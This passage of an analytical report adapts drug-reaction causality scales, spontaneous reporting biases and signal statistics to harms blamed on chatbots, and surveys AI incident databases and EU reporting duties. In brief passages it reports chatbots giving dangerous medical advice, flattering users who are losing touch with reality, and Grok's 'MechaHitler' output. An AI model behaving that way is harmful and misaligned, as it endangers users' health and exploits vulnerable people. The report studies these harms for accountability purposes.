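4. If that probability is low, look for a positive rechallenge or an earlier episode in which the same drug had the same effect on this patient. Either one makes the drug the definite cause. Otherwise the drug is a probable cause if other people have reported the reaction, and a possible one if they haven't.
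5. If the probability is high or unclear, look for objective evidence of how the drug caused the reaction, such as an excessive blood level. Without it, the drug is only a possible cause. With it, the assessor goes on to the patient's earlier episodes and other people's reports.

The enalapril case would again be rated "probable". But an assessor who is unsure about an underlying disease never reaches the question about rechallenge, and so has to ignore what may be the best evidence in the case. Mouton and colleagues found that about half of their assessments left out information on rechallenge or earlier reactions for reasons like this.

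### How often assessors agree

If two trained people give the same case different grades, the grade reflects the assessor as well as the drug. Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, because people will sometimes agree by chance. If $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two assessors agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

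Suppose two doctors each rate 80 percent of cases "probable" and 20 percent "possible". Even if they assigned these labels at random, they would agree on 68 percent of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they agree on 84 percent, they exceed chance by 16 percentage points out of a possible 32, so kappa is 0.16 divided by 0.32, or 0.5. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A global kappa measures agreement among more than two assessors.

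Naranjo and colleagues had two physicians and four pharmacists judge 63 suspected reactions, at first without the Naranjo scale. Gallagher and colleagues, a team of seven investigators, used the scale to rate 40 suspected reactions in children, and those cases helped them design their own tool. They then compared the two methods on another 40 cases. Mouton and colleagues had four experienced assessors judge 48 drug-event pairs. For each pair, two assessors chosen at random used the WHO-UMC system and the other two used the Liverpool tool. Varallo and colleagues had a hospital pharmacist and three final-year pharmacy students judge 44 cases using ten methods.

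| Study | Cases | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Naranjo and colleagues | 63 | No scale 0.21 to 0.40; Naranjo 0.69 to 0.86 (pairs of assessors) |
| Gallagher and colleagues, first set | 40 | Naranjo 0.45; Liverpool 0.48 |
| Gallagher and colleagues, second set | 40 | Naranjo 0.44; Liverpool 0.60 |
| Mouton and colleagues | 48 | WHO-UMC 0.61; Liverpool 0.27 |
| Varallo and colleagues | 44 | WHO-UMC 0.36; Liverpool 0.29; Naranjo 0.20; all ten methods 0.15 to 0.36 |

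Assessors agreed most when the people who invented the scales used them, and much less when outsiders answered the same questions. However, kappa, the measure of agreement, also depends on the mix of cases, so small differences between studies mean little. The children in the Liverpool team's cases often had repeated chemotherapy, so the assessors could see what happened when a child received a drug again, a natural form of "rechallenge". In the first 40 cases, assessors reached a "definite" verdict in 125 of 280 assessments with the Liverpool tool and in only 8 with the Naranjo scale.

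Most of the disagreement came from questions that require judgment. In the study by Mouton and colleagues, the two physicians' odds of rating an underlying disease an unlikely cause were about five times those of the two pharmacists. One pharmacist gave seven of the nine "yes" answers to the question of whether there was objective evidence of how the drug had caused the reaction. All four assessors also felt that the flowchart pushed them toward "probable" in cases they considered definite.

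Training on shared examples seems to help. In *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (2026), three experts used the WHO-UMC system on a few practice cases and missed their target, a kappa of 0.50. After they discussed their disagreements and agreed on how to read the criteria, they reached 0.76 in the main study. A narrower scale can also help. LiverTox cites a Spanish study of 225 suspected liver injuries in which two reviewers had a kappa of 0.17 with the Naranjo scale and 0.71 with RUCAM, a liver-specific method.

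High agreement still wouldn't prove that the assessors were right. Nobody knows the true cause in most of these cases, so researchers can usually compare assessors only with one another or with a panel of experts.

### The Bayesian alternative

Lane and colleagues proposed a method that produces a probability instead of a label. The assessor starts with the prior odds that the drug caused this type of event, then multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each kind of evidence about the patient. In their example, a 17-month-old boy with a viral infection and infected ears developed diarrhea within a day of starting amoxicillin, an antibiotic. The diarrhea lasted until the ten-day course ended, then cleared up within two days.

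If $P(E\mid D)$ is the chance of the event with the drug and $P(E\mid \text{no }D)$ is the chance without it, the prior odds are

$$\frac{P(E\mid D)-P(E\mid \text{no }D)}{P(E\mid \text{no }D)}$$

In a Montreal study, about 10 percent of children on amoxicillin got diarrhea within a week. Lane and colleagues estimated that 2 percent of similar children would have had it anyway. The drug therefore causes about eight cases for every two that it doesn't, so the prior odds that it caused a particular child's diarrhea are about 4 to 1.

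| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds so far |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | | 4.0 |
| He attended day care and it was December, so other causes were more likely | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| The diarrhea began within a day | 1.2 | 1.73 |
| It lasted for the rest of the course | 3.2 | 5.53 |
| It cleared up within two days of the last dose | 1.6 | 8.85 |
| No rechallenge | 1.0 | 8.85 |

Odds of 8.85 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 90 percent. The successful dechallenge added little, because diarrhea that had already lasted so long was fairly likely to end soon whatever the cause. How long the diarrhea lasted was much better evidence, and Lane and colleagues admit that they missed this completely when they first judged the case informally.

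On the Naranjo scale, the boy would probably score 3: one point for earlier reports, two for timing, one for dechallenge, and minus one for other possible causes. That score would make amoxicillin only a "possible" cause, even though the same facts make it 90 percent likely to be the cause. Lanctot and Naranjo (1995), in *Comparison of the Bayesian Approach and a Simple Algorithm*, found the same pattern in other cases. In 113 of 130 ratings, a Bayesian instrument put the chance that the drug was the cause at 75 percent or more, or at 25 percent or less. On the Naranjo scale, nearly all the ratings fell in the middle of the range.

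Assessors seldom use the Bayesian method in routine work, despite its advantages. It requires figures for how common an event is with and without the drug, which nobody has for many drugs. Experts have to estimate what is missing, and in the amoxicillin case one pediatrician estimated most of the likelihood ratios. Lane and colleagues conceded that their method was unsuitable for assessing large numbers of reports quickly. Lanctot and Naranjo suggest using the simple scale for screening and the Bayesian instrument for serious cases, which seems sensible.

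### Applying the questions to a chatbot

Most of the evidence that doctors use has a rough counterpart in a report about an AI system:

| Evidence about a drug | Counterpart for an AI system | What the counterpart helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Rechallenge | Replay | Whether the system can produce such an output |
| Dechallenge | Fixing the system | What led it to produce the output |
| Toxic blood level | Provider's log | Origin and context |
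| Earlier reports of the reaction | Known behavior of the same deployed system | How plausible the reported output is |
| Other diseases or drugs | Fabrication, or another program | Origin |

Everything in the left column is evidence about whether the drug harmed the patient. The AI counterparts are evidence about what the system wrote and why, but hardly any of them help show whether its words contributed to the harm.

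A replay needs no patient, so an investigator can safely repeat it thousands of times, but it doesn't test the reader's reaction to the output. Naranjo scoring would not suit replays, because it always subtracts one point when a rechallenge fails to bring the reaction back, whereas the weight of a failed replay depends on how rare the output is and how many times the investigator tried.

A fix resembles a dechallenge, and it can mislead in the same way. Google made more than a dozen changes after its AI Overviews gave bad answers in 2024, so if a bad answer then disappeared, that would not show which change had removed it. The same problem arises with the patients who may have stopped all their painkillers. But unlike doctors, a provider can repeat the test freely without hurting anyone. If xAI kept the version of Grok that called itself "MechaHitler", it could remove the suspect instruction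 and put it back as often as it liked on a private copy.

A chat log can show that a user was exposed to certain words, much as a blood test can show that a patient was exposed to a drug. But the company that holds the log is usually the one accused, whereas the bromism patient's hospital had no stake in his blood test result. Doctors also know roughly how much bromide is toxic, but there is no such threshold for advice, since one reader may follow what another would dismiss.

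Earlier reports are useful only if they concern the same product. Amoxicillin is the same molecule today as in 1986, so old reports about it still apply, but old reports about ChatGPT may describe a version that no longer exists. An assessor should also count events instead of articles, because the many news stories about the bromism patient all describe one case.

For an AI system, the assessor needs one list of alternative causes for the output and another for the harm, because ruling out the causes on one list doesn't rule out those on the other. Someone may have invented the output, or another program may have written it. Even if the output is genuine, the harm may have come from an illness, another website or a plan the person already had.

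### Where the comparison breaks down

The most important difference is that doctors usually know the patient took the drug. There may be a prescription, an empty bottle or a nurse who handed over the pills. Lane and colleagues mention doubt about whether a patient took the drug in time, but their prior odds assume that the patient took it. In a dispute over a chatbot, the chatbot may never have produced the reported output. If an assessor, after weighing all the evidence, was only 50 percent sure that the boy had taken any amoxicillin, the 90 percent probability that it caused his diarrhea would fall to 45 percent.

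A points scale can hide this problem because points for one link can make up for missing evidence on another. Bromide would score at least 5 as the cause of the bromism patient's psychosis: one point for earlier reports, two for timing, one for the toxic blood level and one for symptoms that hospital staff observed. That makes it a probable cause, but none of those points is evidence that ChatGPT suggested bromide. A scale adapted for AI reports therefore has to grade each link separately.

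Users also help to create the output. A chatbot's user can request a reckless answer or regenerate the response until one appears, whereas a patient can take too much of a drug but can't change its chemistry. The three scales were designed for drugs, so none has a question about whether the user elicited the output. Advice also does harm only if someone decides to act on it. The journalist in *Walters v. OpenAI* didn't believe the false accusation ChatGPT produced, while enalapril can cause a cough in people who have never heard of that side effect.

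The WHO-UMC system's last two categories, conditional and unassessable, can be applied to AI outputs with almost no changes. What ChatGPT told the bromism patient is unassessable, because his doctors never had the log and nobody has produced it since. The public can treat what ChatGPT told the Tumbler Ridge shooter as conditional until the court-ordered release on December 8, 2026, because the logs exist and people will soon be able to read most of them.

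## What goes wrong in collections of unverified drug reports?

A doctor who assesses one suspected drug reaction can question the patient and order tests. Regulators also receive millions of reports about people they never meet, and search them for patterns. Specialists call these spontaneous reports because they arrive unsolicited, without a study design or control group. Like most reports about chatbots, most of them are weak evidence individually. Taken together, they have revealed real dangers but also caused false alarms.

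### How spontaneous reporting works

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) long collected reports about drugs in a database, FAERS. It also runs a vaccine database, VAERS, with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In March 2026 the FDA launched a single platform, AEMS, which replaces FAERS and also displays the VAERS data. The FDA says it had been processing about 6 million reports a year in seven databases. VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database, pools reports from national agencies.

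Patients, relatives and doctors can all report suspected drug reactions, and drug companies must pass on those they learn of. According to Ball and Dal Pan (2022), in *"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance*, FAERS receives nearly two million reports a year from industry and several hundred thousand directly from the public. They list four elements that oblige a company to submit a report: an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspect product and an adverse reaction. A woman who writes that her 71-year-old father got a rash after taking amoxicillin has supplied all four without showing that the drug caused the rash, or even that he took it.

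Companies and agencies then look for duplicates and try to fill in missing details. When more information arrives about a case in FAERS, the FDA stores it as a new version of that case. VAERS staff ask doctors for more information about serious events, according to CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*.

Staff at VAERS, a database of health problems reported after vaccination, accept reports without requiring proof. *Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System*, an encyclopedia article, describes how the anesthesiologist Jim Laidler reported that a vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk. The report went into the database, and he agreed to its deletion after a VAERS representative contacted him about it. The follow-up worked mainly because the claim was absurd, and a false report of a seizure would have given staff no reason to call.

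The FDA warns users of AEMS that nobody has verified the information in the reports and that a report does not establish causation. The official guide to VAERS gives a similar warning, but adds that a report "only confirms that the reported event occurred sometime after vaccine was given". Laidler's report shows that a VAERS report does not confirm even that the event occurred.

### Most reactions go unreported

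*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached a reporting system. In the median study, 94 percent had not, and across the middle half of the studies this figure ranged from 82 to 98 percent.

Severe reactions often go unreported too. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Only 4 percent had been reported to the national program. But the paper also cites an Australian hospital where staff had reported 71.6 percent of severe skin reactions. *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations* cites earlier Swiss studies that found reports for only 3 to 12 percent of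 hospital admissions caused by drug reactions.

Because these rates vary so much, nobody can recover the true number of reactions by multiplying the reports by a fixed factor. Thirty reports would imply about 170 reactions if 82 percent went unreported, 500 if 94 percent did, and 1,500 if 98 percent did.

The reported cases aren't a random sample either. The VAERS guide notes that people are probably more likely to report a serious, unexpected event if it happens soon after a vaccination, even if the timing is a coincidence. Close timing is normally evidence that a product caused an event, but in a reporting database it is also partly why the event was reported.

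### Publicity, lawsuits and new products

Publicity can make people report events they would otherwise have ignored. In 2007 the maker of Eltroxin, a thyroid drug, changed the tablet's inactive ingredients in New Zealand but kept the active ingredient the same. Faasse and colleagues wrote in the BMJ in 2009 that the country's monitoring center had received 14 reports about the drug in the previous 30 years. It then received more than 1,400 in 18 months, as newspapers and television covered patients' complaints. The rate of reports had risen about 2,000-fold. Some patients may well have felt worse, since expecting a side effect can bring on symptoms, but more harmful tablets are unlikely to explain an increase that large.

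Lawsuits have a similar effect because law firms look for clients and file reports on their behalf. In a 2013 study, Stobaugh and colleagues examined FDA reports that linked the acne drug isotretinoin to inflammatory bowel disease. Lawyers had filed 1,944 of the 2,214 reports (88 percent), compared with 3.6 percent of reports about all drugs. A lawyer's report can be true, and lawyers may have better medical records than anyone else. But 2,214 reports that come mostly from lawsuits are much weaker evidence than the same number from doctors who each noticed the problem independently.

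Reporting may also change as a product ages. In 1984 the British researcher J. C. P. Weber described how reports about anti-inflammatory painkillers rose until about the end of their second year on the market and then fell. This pattern, now known as the Weber effect, could make a new drug look more dangerous than an equally safe older one. But Hoffman and colleagues examined 62 drugs that the FDA had approved between 2006 and 2010 and found that most did not follow it. An analyst should therefore look at a product's own reporting history instead of applying a standard correction for age.

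Rule changes can also affect the number of reports. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* attributes much of the growth in Europe's database to non-serious reports from the public, which increased after legal changes took effect in 2012. The United States may soon see a similar increase. *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026) describes a government plan to reimburse doctors who report suspected vaccine injuries. This could reduce under-reporting, but anyone comparing the new counts with the old could mistake the effect of the payments for a change in the vaccines.

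### Counting the same event twice

A patient may report a reaction to the FDA and also to the manufacturer, which has to pass it on. The database then holds two reports of one event, perhaps with different wording. Montes-Grajales, Garcia-Serna and Mestres (2023), in *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on the spontaneous reporting and signal detection*, looked for duplicates by comparing nine fields, including age, sex, region, drug and date. They removed reports that matched in every field, or that differed in only one field by a single missing item or character. Such a rule may merge reports about different patients when the reports contain few details, and it will miss a duplicate if one reporter got the age wrong.

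The number of public VAERS records increased in May 2025 without any new events, because the agencies added later reports about existing cases. The public files had previously contained only the first report for each patient, vaccine and dose. The VAERS guide now warns users not to count the later reports as additional events.

### The missing denominator

A count of reports cannot be interpreted as a rate without knowing how many people used the product and how often the event happens anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Adverse Events Reporting System* notes that the public VAERS database does not contain these background rates. The Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA’s New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* quotes a notice on AEMS stating that the data alone cannot be used to establish event rates, show how rates change or compare products.

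People often ignore such warnings. In May 2021 the Fox News host Tucker Carlson told viewers that 3,362 people had apparently died after getting COVID-19 vaccines in the United States, a figure drawn from VAERS. By then, about 145 million Americans had received at least one dose. At ordinary US death rates, roughly 100,000 people in a group that size would die in any given month, vaccinated or not. Vaccinators also had to report deaths after COVID-19 vaccination regardless of the cause. All 3,362 deaths could therefore have had other causes, though the vaccines could easily have caused a few of them.

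Finding those deaths requires reviewing individual cases. CIDRAP's *Manufacturing a scandal*, an opinion article, reports that FDA staff examined every child's death reported to VAERS after a COVID-19 vaccine from 2021 to 2024, using medical records, autopsy reports and death certificates where they could get them. According to the article, the staff tied none of the deaths definitively to the vaccines. It also accepts that fatal heart inflammation after these vaccines is "rare but real".

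### The proportional reporting ratio

Analysts have a way to look for unusual patterns without knowing how many people took a drug. They compare the share of its reports that mention a particular event with the same share for all other drugs. In this invented example, they want to know whether drug A causes liver injury:

| | Reports of liver injury | Reports of other events |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A | $a=4$ | $b=396$ |
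| All other drugs | $c=1{,}000$ | $d=99{,}000$ |

The proportional reporting ratio, or PRR, is

$$\mathrm{PRR}=\frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)}$$

Liver injury makes up 1 percent of the reports for drug A and 1 percent of those for the other drugs, so the PRR is 1 and nothing looks unusual. Montes-Grajales and colleagues count a result as a signal if the PRR is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and the chi-square statistic, which measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce, is at least 4. A signal is a reason to investigate, but a PRR of 2 does not mean that the drug doubles the risk, because the ratio compares reports with other reports, not with numbers of patients.

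Suppose 80 users of drug A had liver injuries, and people reported 5 percent of them, which gives the four reports in the table. A television program then discusses drug A and the liver. In the next period, another 80 users have liver injuries, but people now report half of them, so $a$ rises to 40 while the other numbers stay the same. Liver injury now makes up 40 of 436 reports, or 9.2 percent, so the PRR is 9.2. The result passes all three thresholds, although the drug is as safe as it was before.

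Publicity can also hide a signal. If a drug has 12 reports of liver injury among 400, its PRR is 3. If news coverage then brings in 1,000 reports of nausea, liver injury falls to 12 reports in 1,400, and the PRR drops below 1. Duplicates distort the ratio too. If someone had filed each of drug A's four original liver reports twice, the PRR would have been almost 2.

### When one product fills the database

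A further problem, known as masking, arises when the comparison group includes another product with unusually many reports of the same reaction. Suppose heart inflammation accounts for 100 of 10,000 reports for each of two similar vaccines, and 20 of 10,000 reports for all other vaccines together. Compared with only those other vaccines, each of the two has a PRR of 5. But if each one's comparison group also includes the other, both PRRs fall to 1.7, which is below the threshold.

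Montes-Grajales and colleagues measured how much this happened during the pandemic. Reports about COVID-19 vaccines made up 49.2 percent of the reports added to VigiBase in 2021. Across VigiBase, FAERS and a Japanese database, 190 drugs had a signal for myocarditis, a type of heart inflammation, when the researchers included these reports, and 280 did when they left them out. Some of the 90 hidden signals were probably false alarms, but nobody would have thought to check them.

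Masking in VAERS became a political issue in 2026. Johnson (2026), in *Sen. Ron Johnson*, accuses US health officials of ignoring a warning in March 2021 that their algorithm would hide signals about COVID-19 vaccines. He also argues that the "sheer volume" of reports was enough to prompt an inquiry without a sophisticated algorithm. This second argument is much weaker than the first because the volume of reports mostly follows the number of doses. The Dutch monitoring center Lareb, which normally collects about 30,000 reports a year, had received more than 233,000 about COVID-19 vaccines by May 2023, and *A national pharmacovigilance centre perspective on pandemic preparedness* found that the peaks followed mass vaccinations.

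*Possible flaws found in early US COVID vaccine safety monitoring* (Tribe, 2026) quotes the vaccinologist Helen Petousis-Harris, who said the masking raised legitimate questions and that discouraging scientists from testing other methods would deserve serious scrutiny. She added that the failure of one method was not evidence that vaccines had caused the hundreds of conditions reported to VAERS. The FDA's algorithm missed myocarditis, but researchers identified it in 2021 through other analyses of VAERS and through other monitoring systems.

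### A warning from 15 reports

Weak reports are most worth collecting when a product has a rare side effect that its trials were too small to detect. RotaShield went on sale in the United States in 1998 as a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea in babies. By July 1999 VAERS had 15 reports of intussusception, a dangerous condition in which part of the bowel slides into the next part. These reports led government experts to the link with the vaccine (Vaxopedia, 2016).

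The 15 reported cases were not alarming in themselves, because the CDC estimated that 14 to 16 vaccinated babies would have developed the condition by chance within a week of a dose. But officials knew that VAERS misses many cases, and most of the reported ones had occurred within a week of the first dose. They recommended suspending the vaccine while they investigated. Studies with comparison groups then confirmed that the vaccine increased the risk, and the manufacturer withdrew RotaShield that October. Later estimates put the risk at about one case per 10,000 vaccinated babies.

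Officials were right to pause vaccination before they had proof. If the reports had been a coincidence, babies would have gone some months without protection against a disease that rarely kills them in the United States. In a country where rotavirus killed many more children, the same 15 reports might not have justified a pause.

Similarly, reports gave an early warning of myocarditis after vaccination, but they couldn't be used to calculate the risk. To estimate it, researchers used the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network of health systems that records confirmed diagnoses in vaccinated and unvaccinated people. According to CIDRAP, the rate in people aged 12 to 39 peaked at about 38 cases per million doses, after the second dose.

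### The same biases in reports about AI

Under-reporting is probably at least as severe for chatbots as for drugs, though nobody has measured it. A person who follows bad medical advice may blame the illness for the harm, and someone who confided in a chatbot about suicide may not want anyone to read the conversation. If the bromism patient had not mentioned ChatGPT to his doctors, his case would have looked like an ordinary poisoning. Researchers can estimate how many drug reactions go unreported by searching hospital records, but doing the same for chatbots would require the provider's logs.

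Funny or shocking outputs spread widely and attract imitations. During the AI Overviews episode, some people added fakes to the reports, and journalists who repeated the searches could add more genuine outputs. Publicity can also change what an AI system produces. When Google's advice about glue on pizza reappeared, it cited a news article about the original mistake.

Duplicates are also harder to find among reports of AI outputs than among drug reports. Drug reports have standard fields for the patient's age and the date of the event, whereas a viral screenshot may have no date, username or version number. One conversation can lead to a social media post, 20 news stories and a lawsuit, each with different details. The best fields for matching reports would be the conversation ID, the time and the exact wording of the output, but most reports lack at least one of these.

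A new model might attract a burst of reports simply because people are curious about it. If the number of reports then falls, an analyst can't easily tell whether the provider fixed a fault or users lost interest.

Masking would be a problem in calculating PRRs for chatbots. If most reports concerned ChatGPT, reports about every other system would be compared mainly with reports about ChatGPT. A fault that all the major chatbots shared, such as flattering users who are losing touch with reality, might produce no signal for any of them.

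Missing denominators are the most serious problem because usually only the provider knows how many conversations took place. Suppose chatbot A has 200 reports of dangerous medical advice and chatbot B has 20. If A held 2 billion conversations and B held 50 million, B's reporting rate is four times as high. Even this comparison may be misleading, because people may use A mostly for programming and B mostly for health questions, so the analyst needs the number of medical conversations on each.

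In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue that a reporting system for AI could reduce this imbalance between companies and regulators. At first, they would require reports only of a few narrowly defined, severe events and leave the rest voluntary, because broad requirements could swamp the system with poor reports. This seems sensible for companies, but it would be a mistake to demand much more evidence from users than the drug agencies do, since the people with the worst injuries may have the least evidence.

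### What many weak reports can support

Suppose an assessor gives each of ten reports a 20 percent chance of being true. If the reports are independent, the chance that at least one is true is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. The assessor can be fairly sure that the system produces this kind of output without knowing which reports are genuine. If all ten people copied one viral post, the chance is still 20 percent. Ten reports from people who don't know each other, written before any publicity, are therefore stronger evidence than 1,000 that followed a news story.

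Specific details make copying easier to rule out. If 40 people in different towns report that a chatbot gave them the same wrong number for a poison control center, and nobody has published that number, it is very unlikely that they all invented it. The timing of the reported conversations may also point to a cause. If they all took place in the four days after an update, engineers should start with that update, as officials looked at the first dose of RotaShield.

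With forty reports, we still wouldn't know how often the chatbot gives the wrong number, or whether a rival does so more often. The reports also wouldn't prove that a particular person received the wrong number, although they would make that person's account easier to believe. A lack of reports would be poor evidence that the chatbot was safe, because many drug reactions go unreported.

But the reports would easily justify asking the provider to correct the number and preserve the relevant logs, because both steps take little effort and a caller who reaches the wrong number may lose vital minutes. The provider could then search those logs for the wrong number and count how many people had received it.

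## What do AI incident databases and reporting laws accept as evidence?

Someone who had collected 40 reports of the same wrong telephone number could send them to a public database of AI incidents, which would probably accept them if a newspaper had covered the story. Reporting laws, by contrast, mostly place duties on the companies that make AI systems, and they don't cover many of the harms that people blame on chatbots.

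### How a case enters the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database collects reported failures so that developers can avoid repeating them. By 2024 it held more than 750 incidents, supported by over 3,000 news stories, legal allegations and other public documents. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) write that anyone can submit a case and that each incident needs at least one published report. They mention no requirement for a transcript or a log.

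The editors define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is implicated. Sidhu and colleagues found the same definition in the editors' guide in February 2026. The word "alleged" lets the editors record a case without deciding whether it is true, which is sensible because they can't demand anyone's logs. But "alleged" applies to the whole event, so a reader can't tell which part is in doubt. In the bromism case, the chatbot's answer is in doubt even though the blood test is solid evidence.

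Some entries carry more precise labels from Goals, Methods and Failures, a classification scheme that researchers added. An annotator records what the system was for, what technology it used and what technical fault made it fail. The annotator marks each item "known" or "potential", copies the relevant passage from the source and gives a reason. Other experts can then upgrade or downgrade the label.

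This is good practice, but in 2024 the scheme covered only 188 incidents, about a quarter of the database. Paeth and colleagues also acknowledge that the core editing method does not explicitly address uncertainty. The labels describe why a system failed, so an annotator could correctly mark a chatbot's technology as "known" when nobody knows whether the chatbot gave the reported answer.

The editors proposed grouping repeated failures as variants of one incident if they have the same causes, produce similar harms and involve the same systems. The 40 reports of a wrong telephone number could then form one incident. But editors seldom know the cause. If some of the 40 people used ChatGPT and others used an app that runs the same model with a different search tool, the two groups may have encountered different faults. Paeth and colleagues describe a similar problem with car crashes, where published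 reports often lack the technical details needed to tell one failure from another.

### Why the editors consider uncertainty unavoidable

Paeth and colleagues distinguish information that is unavailable to the editors from information that nobody can obtain. A provider may know which version of a model answered but not publish it. Other information is missing because the logs recorded too little, or because someone destroyed or corrupted them. Nobody can observe whether the harm would have happened without the AI system. Paeth and colleagues conclude that even a law requiring companies to report would leave gaps, but that these should not prevent reporting in AI, since similar gaps have not prevented it in aviation or cybersecurity.

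They are right about causation, but providers could preserve much of the missing evidence about chatbots by keeping conversations for longer.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, argue that independent incident databases often lack the information needed to learn from an incident and have not received enough cooperation from companies and governments. Most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society.

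### The OECD's monitor and reporting framework

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an AI Incidents Monitor that searches the web for news reports of AI harm and classifies them. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if it led, directly or indirectly, to actual harm, which is a narrower definition than the AI Incident Database's. Suppose a chatbot recommends bromide in place of table salt, and the user's wife throws the jar away before he opens it. The AI Incident Database could record this as a near harm, while the OECD would call it a hazard.

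According to Sidhu and colleagues, the monitor relies on reputable media. This filters out many rumors, but reporters usually can't see a provider's logs either. The New York Times initially reported the fake Google answer about the Golden Gate Bridge as real, so a monitor that relied on reputable newspapers would have had no reason to reject it unless it also checked for the later correction.

In 2025 the OECD published a reporting framework with 29 criteria, which it hopes countries will use as a shared standard. A person who fills it in describes how the system was being used, how independently it acted and whether several systems were involved. The framework also distinguishes a direct cause from a contributing factor, and has categories for overreliance, intentional misuse and human error. These details would help an assessor judge the context and how the system contributed to the harm,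 but a user who has only a screenshot could answer few of the technical questions.

### Europe's duty to report serious incidents

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". If someone has died, suspicion is enough. The final deadlines run from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident:

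| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a serious incident that also breaks EU law across several countries | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later, so it doesn't need proof before it reports.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), an incident or malfunction has a causal link to a harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. Lane and colleagues used a similar definition for drugs. The link can be indirect, as when an AI system misreads a medical scan and a doctor who relies on that reading gives the wrong treatment.

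An assessor who is 75 percent sure of each link (the origin, the context and the contribution) should be only 42 percent sure of the whole claim, because the probabilities multiply. That falls short of a "more probable than not" standard, though it might still count as a reasonable likelihood. But the Commission probably did not mean its test to cover origin, because asking what would have happened without the incident assumes that the incident took place.

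The draft treats a system as the cause of an incident only if people used it for its intended purpose or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way. It excludes incidents that result from "wrong, unexpected use". A provider could therefore argue that it has no duty to report an output that took elaborate elicitation. This argument would be weaker if the user had merely said they were in a hurry, since most companies could foresee that.

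Article 73 also protects evidence. Before telling the authorities, a provider may not alter the system while investigating it in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The draft's examples include software updates, configuration changes and edits to log files. Under such a rule, a company in xAI's position in July 2025 would have had to notify the authorities before it experimented with the faulty instruction. Notifying them takes little time and would give outsiders a chance to ask for a copy of the old version.

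The guidance does not appear to be final. The AI Act required it by August 2, 2025, but the European Commission published only a draft that September. The Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments until November 7. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still lists the guidance as a draft in *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page that takes account of the law's July 2026 amendments. Several of the draft's lists end in an ellipsis where more examples should be.

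Even a finished version would not cover the bromism case, because ChatGPT was not a high-risk system. Article 73 also places no duty on the person who was harmed, since it applies to providers and, in some cases, to organizations that use AI systems, but not to private users.

### Which dates the Digital Omnibus moved

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the AI Act's timetable. The new dates below come from a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)* reproduces the earlier timetable.

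| Rules | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |

The Omnibus also gave countries until August 2027 to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI under official supervision.

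Sources disagree about when the EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents starts. Latvijas Banka gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the starting dates, but Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* (2026) lists the duty as in force since August 2, 2026. The wording of the law favors the earlier date, because the amended Act's *Article 113* postpones the first three sections of Chapter III, and the reporting duty is in Article 73, which belongs to a different chapter.

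In practice, the reporting duty may start closer to the later dates. It depends on the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and those rules are in the postponed sections, so an authority would probably struggle to enforce it before then. The duties to keep logs are also in those sections. If the earlier date is correct, companies have to report incidents well over a year before the law requires them to keep the records that would show what happened.

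### What providers of general-purpose models must report

The AI Act places a separate duty on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. Since August 2025, these providers have had to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. This duty could well apply to a death that ChatGPT contributed to, because it doesn't depend on whether the chatbot is a high-risk system.

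Providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Under the code, they commit to reporting the chain of events that led to the incident and describing the model's outputs, as far as they can reconstruct them. That qualification is reasonable because nobody can describe a deleted answer in full, but a provider that keeps outputs only briefly may have little to report.

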